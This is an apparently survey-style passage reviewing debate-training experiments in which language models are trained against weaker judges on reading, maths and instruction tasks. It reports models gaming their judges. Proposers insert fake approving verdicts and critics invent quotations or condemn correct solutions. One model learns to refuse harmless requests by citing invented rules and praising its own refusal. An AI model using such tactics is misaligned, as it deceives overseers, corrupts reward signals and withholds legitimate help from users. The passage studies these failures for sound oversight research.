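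The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. This left little for a model to learn except how to make a guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer Llama model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered a great deal. They repeated only the version with general preferences and did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often people would have accepted the new model's mistakes.

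Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They argued that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that a reward model that can't see the story is like a person with no time to check it. They also pointed out that judges in QuALITY debates can't see the story either. However, those judges knew which quotations a program had verified, while Wen's reward models had no such check on invented evidence.

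The human error rates are real measurements, but for the reading task they come from training in which the model could seldom find the truth and was not rewarded for finding it. That makes the experiment more like consultancy than Wen and colleagues intended, since a consultant's reward doesn't depend on being right either. The programming results are more reliable, though that experiment had faults too. The training program cut off the descriptions of about 30% of the problems, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

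### Raising the pressure in steps

Arnesen's consultant trained only briefly, so we can't infer from its results what stronger optimisation would do. In 2026, a group of researchers tested stronger optimisation with a new version of the pixel game from the 2018 proposal. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed a small classifier, the judge, only four of them. In the one-player version, an agent names what the image shows and chooses all four cells. In the debate version, an opponent chooses two of the cells to make the judge doubt the agent's answer. The researchers call the one-player version consultancy, but the agent chooses its own answer, picking whichever one it predicts the judge will rate highest, so this is another single-player baseline.

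Neither player learns. A program calculates how the judge would respond to every possible choice of cells, and the researchers control how fully the players exploit that knowledge by making them quantilizers, which rank their options from best to worst and pick at random from the top k. The one-player agent has 58,905 options, the number of ways to choose four cells out of 36, so it can be anywhere from perfectly optimised against the judge (k = 1, where it always plays its best move) to completely random (k = 58,905).

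The judge in the main experiment was trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen. The table shows how often the agent's own answer was correct in four of the six image sets. The altered sets lack the simplest visual cues, and the debate figures come from four-turn debates.

| Images | Random cells | Fully optimised, alone | Fully optimised, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
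| Handwritten digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Small photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Full optimisation made the lone agent's answers less accurate in all six sets. An agent that expects to show random cells does best by naming the answer that the judge favours on average, which is usually right. If it can choose the cells freely, it can look for the rare combination of four that makes the judge confident in something false. This is much harder when an opponent chooses two of the cells.

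Yet even at the best level of optimisation for each set, debate was at most 2.9 points more accurate than random cells. The researchers concluded that the opponent mainly kept the agent away from the judge's worst mistakes. They saw little sign of the larger benefit that the analogy with complexity theory suggests.

With a lone agent, the judge's own accuracy rose before it fell on five of the six sets, peaking 78% to 95% of the way to full optimisation. On the altered digits, it was 58% with random cells, reached about 79% as the agent learned to choose informative ones, and dropped to 72% at full optimisation. Arnesen's flat result could come from a part of such a curve where the gains and losses roughly cancel, but a single short training run isn't enough to tell.

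The researchers also tried updating the judge after each batch of games, using the true labels and the cells the players had chosen. This judge could also see the agent's answer. Once it had adapted to selected evidence, adding an opponent made almost no difference. The lone agent was right 94.4% of the time on ordinary digits, compared with 94.1% for the best debate format, and 75.5% of the time on altered clothing, compared with 76.2%. The judge had learned to accept the agent's answer most of the time but give it a low score when the cells showed it was false.

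This result may not carry over to arguments in words. Four random cells often reveal a lot about a picture, but four random lines from a novel rarely answer a question about its plot. A judge reading an argument can also use the debaters' reasoning, which a handful of cells can't provide. Retraining the judge this way also requires the true answers. On questions where nobody has them, the judge's blind spots remain, so protection against a player who exploits them is still useful.

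## Training on maths problems where the model gives its own answer

In 2026, two teams trained a proposer and a critic on maths problems, using a weaker, frozen judge. In their main debate runs, the teams used the answer key only to measure progress.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the larger of the two projects. The smaller one used openly available models and trained each set-up only once. In both, the proposer solved more problems after debate training than after training with the same weak judge but no opponent. DeepMind's judge stayed reliable for much of the training, while the judge in the smaller project increasingly rejected correct solutions.

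### Three ways to reward the same proposer

Kenton and colleagues took their problems from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for secondary-school students. They trained on half the problems and measured accuracy on the other half. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves 66.7% of the second half on its own. The model in training belongs to the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It starts slightly below the judge's accuracy but exceeds it after a little training. Developers would face a similar situation if they used an existing model to judge its successor.

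The team compared three kinds of reward. In the single-player baseline, the judge reads the solution and votes on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Debate adds one short critique before the vote. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks the final answer against the answer key, so it shows roughly how well the proposer could do with a reward that is always right.

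In the single-player baseline, the proposer's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, while its reward kept climbing. The judge's MCC fell steadily. With debate, the MCC held up for much longer. The proposer's accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and stayed near its peak.

In one published debate, the problem was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that three positive numbers could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that they could not, because at that limit an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer. The proposer's answer of about 15.86 was close to the true minimum of about 15.97, so it would not have looked suspicious on its own. In another debate, the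 critic raised an empty objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it.

### Recovering 45% of the gap

The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached.

| Training | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

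A developer who replaces the answer key with the judge's opinion loses the difference between the last row and the first. Kenton and colleagues measure debate by how much of that loss it makes good:

(debate − baseline) / (verifiable − baseline) = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage represents a gain of only 2.1 points, because the whole gap is under 5 points. It also depends heavily on the peak accuracy with verifiable rewards, which comes from a single run. If the true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap with the same accuracy. Measured from the start of training, when the proposer solved about 65% of the problems, verifiable rewards added about 12 points, debate nearly 10, and the judge alone between 7 and 8. Training with a weak judge and no critic could therefore produce most of the improvement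 possible with the answer key, if someone stopped it at the right moment.

The team calculates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warns that this figure is too high. The calculation treats every solution as independent, but attempts at the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the 2.1-point difference. If this correlation made the data only as informative as a quarter as many independent solutions, the standard error would double and the probability would fall to about 93%.

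The way the peaks were chosen adds a further, probably small, bias. For each run, the team found the step with the best validation accuracy and reported the accuracy around that step on the same problems. This makes every peak look slightly too high. It may also favour debate, because a run whose accuracy stays near its peak has more chances of a lucky high reading than one whose accuracy soon declines. The most likely reading of the data is still that debate has a modestly higher peak, but 99.87% overstates the evidence for this.

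### Why it matters that accuracy stayed up

Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak than that the peak was higher. The baseline's 72.6% comes from a checkpoint that the researchers found using the answer key. A developer without the key sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

As an invented example, suppose a lone proposer's accuracy at four checkpoints is 65%, 72%, 68% and 60%, while the judge accepts 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of its solutions. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest reward gets the last one, which is less accurate than the untrained model. If accuracy under debate training is 65%, 70%, 74% and 74%, the developer can release either of the last two checkpoints. Debate's best checkpoint is only 2 points more accurate than the lone proposer's best, but the model the developer would release is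 14 points more accurate.

A small answer key would remove much of this advantage. If experts could answer 400 problems, accuracy measured on those problems would have a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to notice a 10-point decline and stop training, though not to find exactly when accuracy peaked. Debate's advantage is largest where developers can't get even a small answer key, for instance when they want a model to write maintainable code or do open-ended research.

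It isn't clear why debate held up. The team guesses that a reliable judge lets the model learn mathematics for longer before learning persuasion earns more reward. They don't know why accuracy levelled off short of the result with verifiable rewards. In their account of the project, Kenton and colleagues also suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws unless something prevents it. They regard debate as a possible safeguard, but the judge in a debate is also a fixed source of reward, so the plateau in accuracy during these runs doesn't guarantee one in a longer run.

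A test with less data suggests why a lone proposer learns to exploit the judge so readily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, every kind of training progressed faster but generalised less well to new problems. Generalisation fell much more with verifiable rewards than with the judge's reward. They infer that persuading a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics. A trick that depends on the judge's weaknesses works on nearly any problem, whereas a method for counting arrangements doesn't help with geometry. So the model might learn such a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

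### A judge with less time to think

Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only after they removed the judge's private reasoning. They had expected extra turns to matter more for a judge that couldn't work out the answer itself.

A lone proposer quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal after the critique slowed it further. The proposer's accuracy was also higher with each added turn, and with both it nearly matched the accuracy that debate had reached with the ordinary judge.

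With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the ordinary judge's but declined at a similar rate. The team suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. A judge with a low but steady MCC still favours correct solutions, whereas a falling MCC is a sign that one of the players has found a way to persuade the judge whether or not the solution is correct.

This is the best evidence so far from a training run that later turns are worth having. In the 2018 theory, each turn helps by bringing the dispute closer to something the judge can check. But a rebuttal also takes the last word away from the critic, and this alone could have made the game fairer. The transcripts give limited support to both explanations. The judge paid more attention to mathematical details when there was a rebuttal, but the rebuttals relied heavily on emphasis and accusation.

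Taking away the judge's reasoning makes it a worse judge and also puts it further behind the proposer. Kenton and colleagues believe that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it is judging. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two effects by training two small models without critics against a range of frozen judges on primary-school word problems. Models tended to fool their judges less when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings). The gap in ability between judge and model predicted this less well. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge that was further ahead of its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

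Twelve pairings were too few to separate the explanations formally, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model in training. Wang's results therefore don't directly contradict the DeepMind team, but they suggest that improving the judge may be worthwhile even if the model in training improves just as fast.

### Telling the players to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also wrote prompts that told the players to deceive the judge. The proposer had to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and arrive at a wrong answer. In some runs, the critic had to argue for the wrong verdict, which meant attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones.

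The proposer obeyed at first, so its accuracy began far below the usual level. It was bad at deception, sometimes jumping to an answer that its own working didn't support, and in one solution it even mentioned that the answer was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised accuracy to about the same peak as with ordinary prompts, whether or not there was a critic. The team thinks solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error from the judge. As before, the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic.

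When both players had misleading prompts and debated before the weakened judge, the proposer still became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate with the same judge. But the judge's verdicts were worse, and the critic kept inventing errors until the end of training. The critic may have kept doing this because the reward discourages it from defending wrong solutions but not from attacking correct ones.

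A lone proposer with the misleading prompt took longer to exploit the weakened judge than one with the ordinary prompt, which looks odd. According to the researchers, it spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the prompt, and by then its reward was already so high that tricks could add little.

These tests show that the reward can override an instruction. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, they are a mild challenge, because an aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to override. The explanation also depends on the model being able to solve the problems, since otherwise finding the right answer is no longer the easier way to win.

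### Two attempts to do without a critic

The team tried two ways of helping the judge that needed less compute. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded only the one it preferred. The team hoped that seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one would make the judge less likely to accept the wrong one. The proposer exploited this judge faster than it exploited the ordinary single-player judge, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

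Arnesen's experiments might have suggested a better outcome, because a judge who read speeches by two separate consultants was nearly as accurate as one who read a debate. But those consultants defended opposite answers, and the judge knew that exactly one was right. Two solutions by the same model to the same maths problem often reach the same answer. The judge still has to prefer one, so when both are right or both are wrong, the reward can depend only on how they are written. The judge also sees no criticism of either solution from the other.

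In the second attempt, the team asked the proposer to set out its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one by one. The judge's checks didn't improve, and accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The team speculates that the proposer did worse mathematics because it was also working to follow the format.

Both were side experiments, and the comparison of two solutions used no separate validation problems. They show that the ordinary single-player baseline was not especially easy to beat.

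### Critics trained with the answer key

In the main runs, the critic's reward levelled off early. To test whether the critic was limited by its ability to find errors or by its ability to explain them, Kenton and colleagues had a fixed model write the solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key in its reward.

In one version, the critic gave its own verdict on each solution and was rewarded for being right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones. It improved only slowly at this, which suggests that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions but had trouble conveying what it knew to the judge.

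In the prompted debates about code and logic, a critic helped only if it classified answers better than the judge did. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an essay on those debates, adds that the judge must also treat criticism as a reason to check the answer rather than as testimony from an authority. The DeepMind experiment suggests that meeting the first condition isn't enough, even when training rewards the critic for conveying the truth. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, but the researchers didn't determine which.

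The rules probably made the critic's job harder too. The judge must rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even a judge that accepts that the critic has found a fault must therefore solve the problem itself to be sure of the verdict, and it isn't very good at that. Unlike in the 2018 example about counting primes, where finding one false count settles the dispute, finding one false step often doesn't settle these debates. This may partly explain why debate fell short of verifiable rewards.

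### The smaller project

The other team, whose results appeared in July 2026, used problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with about 30 billion weights. The main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The team tested a short debate, with one solution and one critique, and a longer one that added a rebuttal and a second critique. For comparison, they also trained one proposer with the judge but no critic, and another with verifiable rewards.

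As they had expected, the lone proposer finished with the lowest accuracy on new problems, verifiable rewards with the highest, and both kinds of debate in between. Accuracy rose in all four runs.

The order disappeared when another copy of the Qwen model acted as the judge. That judge already classified almost every solution correctly at the start of training, so a critic could do little to improve its accuracy.

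The Llama judge's accuracy in the longer debates dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. Most of the drop came from the judge rejecting correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but to a lesser degree and more gradually. The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising with both judges.

These results come from one random seed, so they can't show how much the order of the lines would vary between runs. The comparison with the lone proposer also somewhat favours debate. The team put more effort into improving the prompts for debate than for the baseline, and admitted they were partly aiming for a positive result.

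### How a proposer can learn from a judge that rejects good work

Solutions can get better while verdicts get worse, as in the earlier example of the intimidating critic, and the advantages show how strongly training still favours correct solutions. The smaller project had the model play eight debates on each problem and subtracted the average reward of the eight solutions from each one's own reward. Suppose a share p of the solutions is correct, and the judge accepts correct solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b, so the expected advantages are

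correct solution: (1 − p)(a − b)

wrong solution: −p(a − b)

Only the difference between a and b matters. If the critic lowers both by the same amount, the advantages stay the same on average.

In this made-up example, three quarters of the solutions are correct.

| | Early in training | After the critic learns to condemn everything |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (a) | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted (b) | 40% | 10% |
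| Judge accuracy | 82.5% | 45% |
| Expected advantage of a correct solution | +0.125 | +0.05 |
| Expected advantage of a wrong solution | −0.375 | −0.15 |

The push towards correct solutions keeps two fifths of its original force.

A lone proposer that exploits its judge does more damage than a critic that does so. If a phrase persuades the judge, only the solutions that contain it get higher rewards, so the algorithm reinforces the phrase. When a critic discovers such a phrase, it appears in the critiques of all eight solutions and lowers all their rewards. Subtracting the average reward removes most of that effect, and the proposer itself hasn't learned a trick. This would explain why proposers in the smaller project kept improving under a judge that had become very unreliable.

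The protection has limits. Suppose the judge gives a plain yes or no, and the critic becomes so effective that the judge accepts only 3% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. All eight solutions will then fail on about 82% of problems, and the proposer will learn nothing from those problems. If the critic gets as good at discrediting correct solutions as wrong ones, a − b falls to zero and the reward contains no information. DeepMind's preliminary runs may have reached that point. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed when they set no limit on how much the critic could write.

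Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. On that view, a critic who lies is still doing its job if the proposer learns to write solutions that stand up to attack. The smaller project's team made a similar point, but considered the spurious critiques a serious flaw in the format and perhaps their most important observation.

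### Why one judge held up and the other did not

The DeepMind team reports that a judge is harder to exploit with a critic than without one, and the other team reports that a judge got worse during debate training. Both findings could be true of the same run. But DeepMind's judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the projects differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Smaller project |
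|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder, about 65% solved at the start | Easier, mostly within the model's ability |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasons first and votes eight times | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Critic's private reasoning | Any length | Up to 768 tokens |
| Critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Debate runs | 4 | 1 for each format and judge |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the choice of problems. The Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training began, and they believe this led the other team to restrict the model's reasoning so that it had something left to learn. Some of the rise in accuracy may then have come from learning to fit a solution into 768 tokens rather than from learning new mathematics. The restriction could also have encouraged bad critiques, since a critic with few tokens for checking a solution may find it easier to condemn every solution.

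Easy problems also give the critic fewer chances to gain by being honest. If 90% of solutions are correct, the critic can honestly object in only one debate in ten, and in the other nine it can increase its reward only by misleading the judge. If 70% are correct, it has three times as many real errors to find.

Easy problems leave a proposer little room to exploit the judge and a critic a lot of room, which fits what happened in the smaller project. Zhou (2026) notes in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, because the rate can't exceed 100%. In Zhou's own runs, with a model that had little room to reason, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A model that is right 90% of the time could produce a gap of at most 10 points.

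The risk of exploitation also depends on the judge. DeepMind's judge became much easier to exploit when it could no longer reason privately, even though the problems and debaters stayed the same. In Wang's tests, a model with only half a billion weights, trained alone, raised the share of its wrong answers that the judge Llama 3.1 8B accepted from 28% to 76%, without becoming more accurate. Judges of about the same size from other model families did noticeably better or worse, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to how well a judge will resist exploitation.

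The limit on the length of the critic's speeches probably explains more of the difference between the two projects' results than any other factor. When the DeepMind team trained without a limit, their critic soon won nearly every debate, even though the problems were hard and the judge could reason. Hard problems and a reasoning judge were therefore not enough to prevent an outcome close to the smaller project's. The limit wasn't enough by itself either, since the judge without private reasoning was much less reliable even when critiques were short.

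Chance may also have played a part. DeepMind's four debate runs used different word limits or prompts and still gave similar results, so its judge's reliability is unlikely to be due to a lucky run. The other team had only one run of each kind, but the critic learned the same behaviour with two different judges. Carro and colleagues, who took part in neither project, conclude from both that debate training is promising and that preventing judge exploitation remains an open challenge. Training the Qwen debaters again with a 100-word limit on critiques would show how much of the difference is due to the limit.

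## How trained debaters exploit a particular judge, and what limits it

In both maths projects, the players learned to sway the judge with writing that had little to do with mathematics. The researchers identified these habits by reading transcripts. Most of them worked because of some feature of the judge or the rules, so players trained with a different judge might well learn different habits.

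### Proposers who write their own verdict

In the most blatant case, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind found that the proposer in their single-player baseline added comments to its solutions that approved of the work in the voice of the judge or a nonexistent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark.

In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, we know only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch. The order then depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 are still on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed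 letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after lunch when some of the others have already been typed, and the correct answer is 704.

After its answer, the proposer wrote several paragraphs in which an imaginary critic found nothing wrong and an imaginary judge approved. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. Its summary put letter 9 last instead of first, contradicting the solution it approved, but it didn't identify that letter 9 could go in more than one place.

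The rules made this easy. The judge reads the solution as one block of text of any length, so the proposer can include something that looks like an evaluation. Language models tend to continue a text in the direction it is already going, so a judge that has just read a favourable evaluation may be more likely to write another. Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that proposers trained with a critic were not writing such comments late in training, perhaps because a critic gives the judge a competing account of the solution.

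The lone proposer also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It took mathematical shortcuts too, and these continued even with a critic. The judge can solve only about two thirds of these problems itself, so it often couldn't tell a legitimate shortcut from a gap. Its instructions also allowed well-known facts without proof and let the judge decide which facts were well known, which helps a proposer that states a doubtful claim as if everyone knew it.

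Exploitation can be much harder to spot. In Wang's runs on primary-school word problems, the wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions, which a search for strange phrases would have missed. In one, every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The judges had to answer yes or no immediately, with no chance to redo the sum.

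### Critics who object to everything

DeepMind's critic developed two main strategies against the ordinary judge. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, and it quibbled about the wording of the problem, for instance whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex.

The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won one or two. Because the critic's reward was its share of the votes, one vote gave it a reward of 0.125, while an honest concession usually got nothing. Averaging the votes therefore rewards the critic for raising doubts that don't change the verdict.

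The critic behaved worse against the weakened judge, which had to reply in fewer than fifty words. It regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes by the proposer. The judge had the solution and could in principle have checked the quotations against it, but the word limit left almost no room to do so.

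A program like the one that checked quotations in the story debates could search the proposer's solution for the words the critic claims to quote. This would make invented quotations less useful to the critic, but it would not catch false accounts of what the solution means. Kenton and colleagues don't report trying this.

When the smaller project's critic condemned solutions, it used emotional language and often complained that they were not complete proofs, a complaint that applies to almost any short solution, including correct ones. In the longer debates, the critic agreed with the solution in its first speech and then condemned it in its last. The team blamed the reward, which gave the critic nothing for being honest about a correct solution, and the rule that let the critic speak last. Agreeing at first also leaves the proposer with nothing to rebut.

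Warning the judge did not prevent any of this. DeepMind instructed its judge to ignore persuasive language and to remember that the critic's job was to find flaws even in correct solutions. The weakened judge received the same instructions, and the critic's bluffs still worked on it.

### Tests for overfitting to one judge

Researchers usually test for overfitting by comparing a model's performance on its training questions with its performance on new ones. This comparison doesn't detect judge exploitation, because the tricks that fool the judge on training questions also work on new ones, as they did in DeepMind's single-player runs.

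A more useful test is to keep the same questions but change the judge. When Arnesen and colleagues switched the judge to GPT-4o, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

The result for debaters is encouraging, but a high correlation only means that checkpoints that did well with one judge also did well with the other. If the same trick works on both judges, the correlation will be high even though the debaters are exploiting them. GPT-4o and the training judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, come from the same company and may well share weaknesses, so a judge from another developer would make the test stricter.

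Researchers can also check the judge regularly on questions with known answers. If the judge starts accepting more wrong solutions, the proposer is probably exploiting it, and if it starts rejecting more correct ones, as happened in the smaller project, the critic probably is.

The accuracy figures from such checks can also overstate how much mathematics a model has learned from its judge. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings of a model with a judge, the model's answers during training became more accurate at first, in one case rising from 23% to 47%. But when Wang had the models give their single most likely answer to 200 new problems, no pairing improved by more than 4 percentage points on average.

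In the four pairings that Wang examined more closely, the models had mostly become less random. They more often chose the answer to which they already gave the highest probability, without getting better at finding the correct one. Training with the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points on new problems, so for that model at least, the problem was the judge's reward. A reliable check therefore needs new questions and the same method of choosing an answer each time.

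Researchers can look for signs of exploitation in the judge's replies without an answer key. In DeepMind's single-player baseline, the replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, as the judge increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of checking them. Shorter replies are a reason to read some transcripts, but they don't prove exploitation, because the weakened judge's replies got shorter in every format, including debates with a rebuttal, where its verdicts were most reliable.

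### What a word limit costs

In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic came to dominate, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's bias towards longer arguments. They think that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

The team tried limiting critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. The team did not report any higher limits, so we don't know how much longer critiques could get before the judge became unreliable.

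A fixed word limit may leave a critic with an honest objection too little room to explain it. A hundred words were enough to expose the unreachable minimum in DeepMind's published debate, but they might not be enough for an error that only shows up after a long calculation. If harder problems need longer explanations and judges remain biased towards length, a fixed limit will do the most harm on the questions where people most need help.

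A word limit also doesn't restrict what a critique says, and an invented quotation fits easily into fifty words. A limit helps only if the judge can usually recognize a short, bad argument as bad, as DeepMind's ordinary judge could.

### Proposals that still need testing

The smaller project's team suggested a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Whether this would work depends on who decides. Suppose an empty criticism of a correct solution has a 40% chance of winning a reward of 1, while a concession earns 0. If the critic pays a penalty L with probability d, the criticism is worth

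0.4 − dL

on average. If d is 20%, the penalty has to be more than 2 before conceding becomes the better choice.

But the penalty will sometimes fall on honest critics. If 10% of honest objections are wrongly classed as spurious, a penalty of 2 lowers an honest critic's reward by an average of 0.2 per objection. The proposer also has an incentive to call every critique spurious, and if the same weak judge decides which ones are, it has to recognise the arguments that have been fooling it. The penalty would therefore need to be based on something more reliable than the judge's opinion, such as a program that checks quotations or calculations.

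The team also proposed that both players write their final statements at the same time, which would remove the critic's advantage of replying to everything the proposer has said. A critic could still agree at first and denounce the solution at the end, because the proposer would write its last statement without seeing the denunciation. A rule against new objections in the final speech, which many debating competitions have, would address that tactic more directly if the judge could enforce it.

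Neither proposal comes with results from a training run. The team is unsure whether patches like these can make the game robust or whether debaters will find a subtler way to exploit the judge after each one.

### Whether a better judge would be enough

The table uses Wang's results to compare Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes. It shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted from the same small model. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

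| Judge's size (weights) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

The largest judge was clearly the hardest to fool, but it ended up accepting almost half of the wrong answers. Two judges of similar size from other model families ended up accepting 76% and 89% of them.

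Judges that reason before answering might do better, since they can check the work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained models to follow general instructions, without a critic, and had a judge score each response from 0 to 9. The reference was a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which supplied the scores used to train the smaller judges and later evaluated the trained models.

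Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up exploiting it. The judge's scores approached the maximum while the reference model's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a detailed marking guide or penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point didn't prevent it either.

With reasoning judges, the scores given by the reference model also kept rising. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses of one model trained this way, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited an invented rule against the request, then added an assessment praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in more than 100 responses they inspected.

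The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 chooses the better of two responses, this small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much more capable models. The reference model's instructions already contained rules against manipulative responses, and the trick still worked after Liu and colleagues added more rules aimed specifically at it.

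Testing with a second judge, as Arnesen did, can reveal tricks that work on only one judge, but it would not have revealed this one. Shared habits of reasoning may be part of the explanation, because the judges that led to these results had learned from written examples of the reference model's reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without those examples, the models exploited those judges but did not persuade the reference model.

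Ordinary tests gave little warning that training with two judges would lead to very different behaviour. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference model, a judge with 14 billion weights that didn't reason scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge with eight billion weights scored 89.3. A shorter training run would also have missed the trick, because the scores given by the reference model rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably as the models discovered it.

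These models had no opponent. A critic could have told the judge that the request was harmless and the rule was invented, and DeepMind's results suggest that this kind of help matters. But a critic could also learn to cite invented rules. Better judges are still worth having, and they might allow longer critiques. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 for a small judge to about 0.13 for stronger ones. It describes the stronger judges as less biased but not unbiased, and training can amplify whatever bias remains.

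### Several judges instead of one

A panel of judges may be harder to fool than a single judge, because one judge may not share another's blind spots. Suppose a trick fools each judge 30% of the time and the judges err independently. It will fool a majority of three judges about 22% of the time and a majority of seven about 13% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it will fool the majority 30% of the time however many there are.

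Real model judges are closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured the correlation ρ between the errors of judges from the same family. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation between judges' errors (ρ) was between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 judges, so seven votes were little more informative than one. For panels of stronger judges from MiniMax, ρ was about 0.7, which made seven votes about as informative as 1.4 independent ones. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent.

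Training debaters against a panel of judges could make the judges' errors more correlated, even if those errors looked fairly independent beforehand. A debater that needs a majority gains little from a trick that fools one judge in seven, so the reward favours tricks that exploit weaknesses most of the judges share.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and models on their debates about little-known technologies. Some panels voted, and others discussed the debate before giving their final answers. The researchers instructed the model judges to start with either a correct or an incorrect general belief about the topic. The table shows the accuracy of group decisions for voting and of individual judges for discussion.

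| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of one model, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven copies of one model, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
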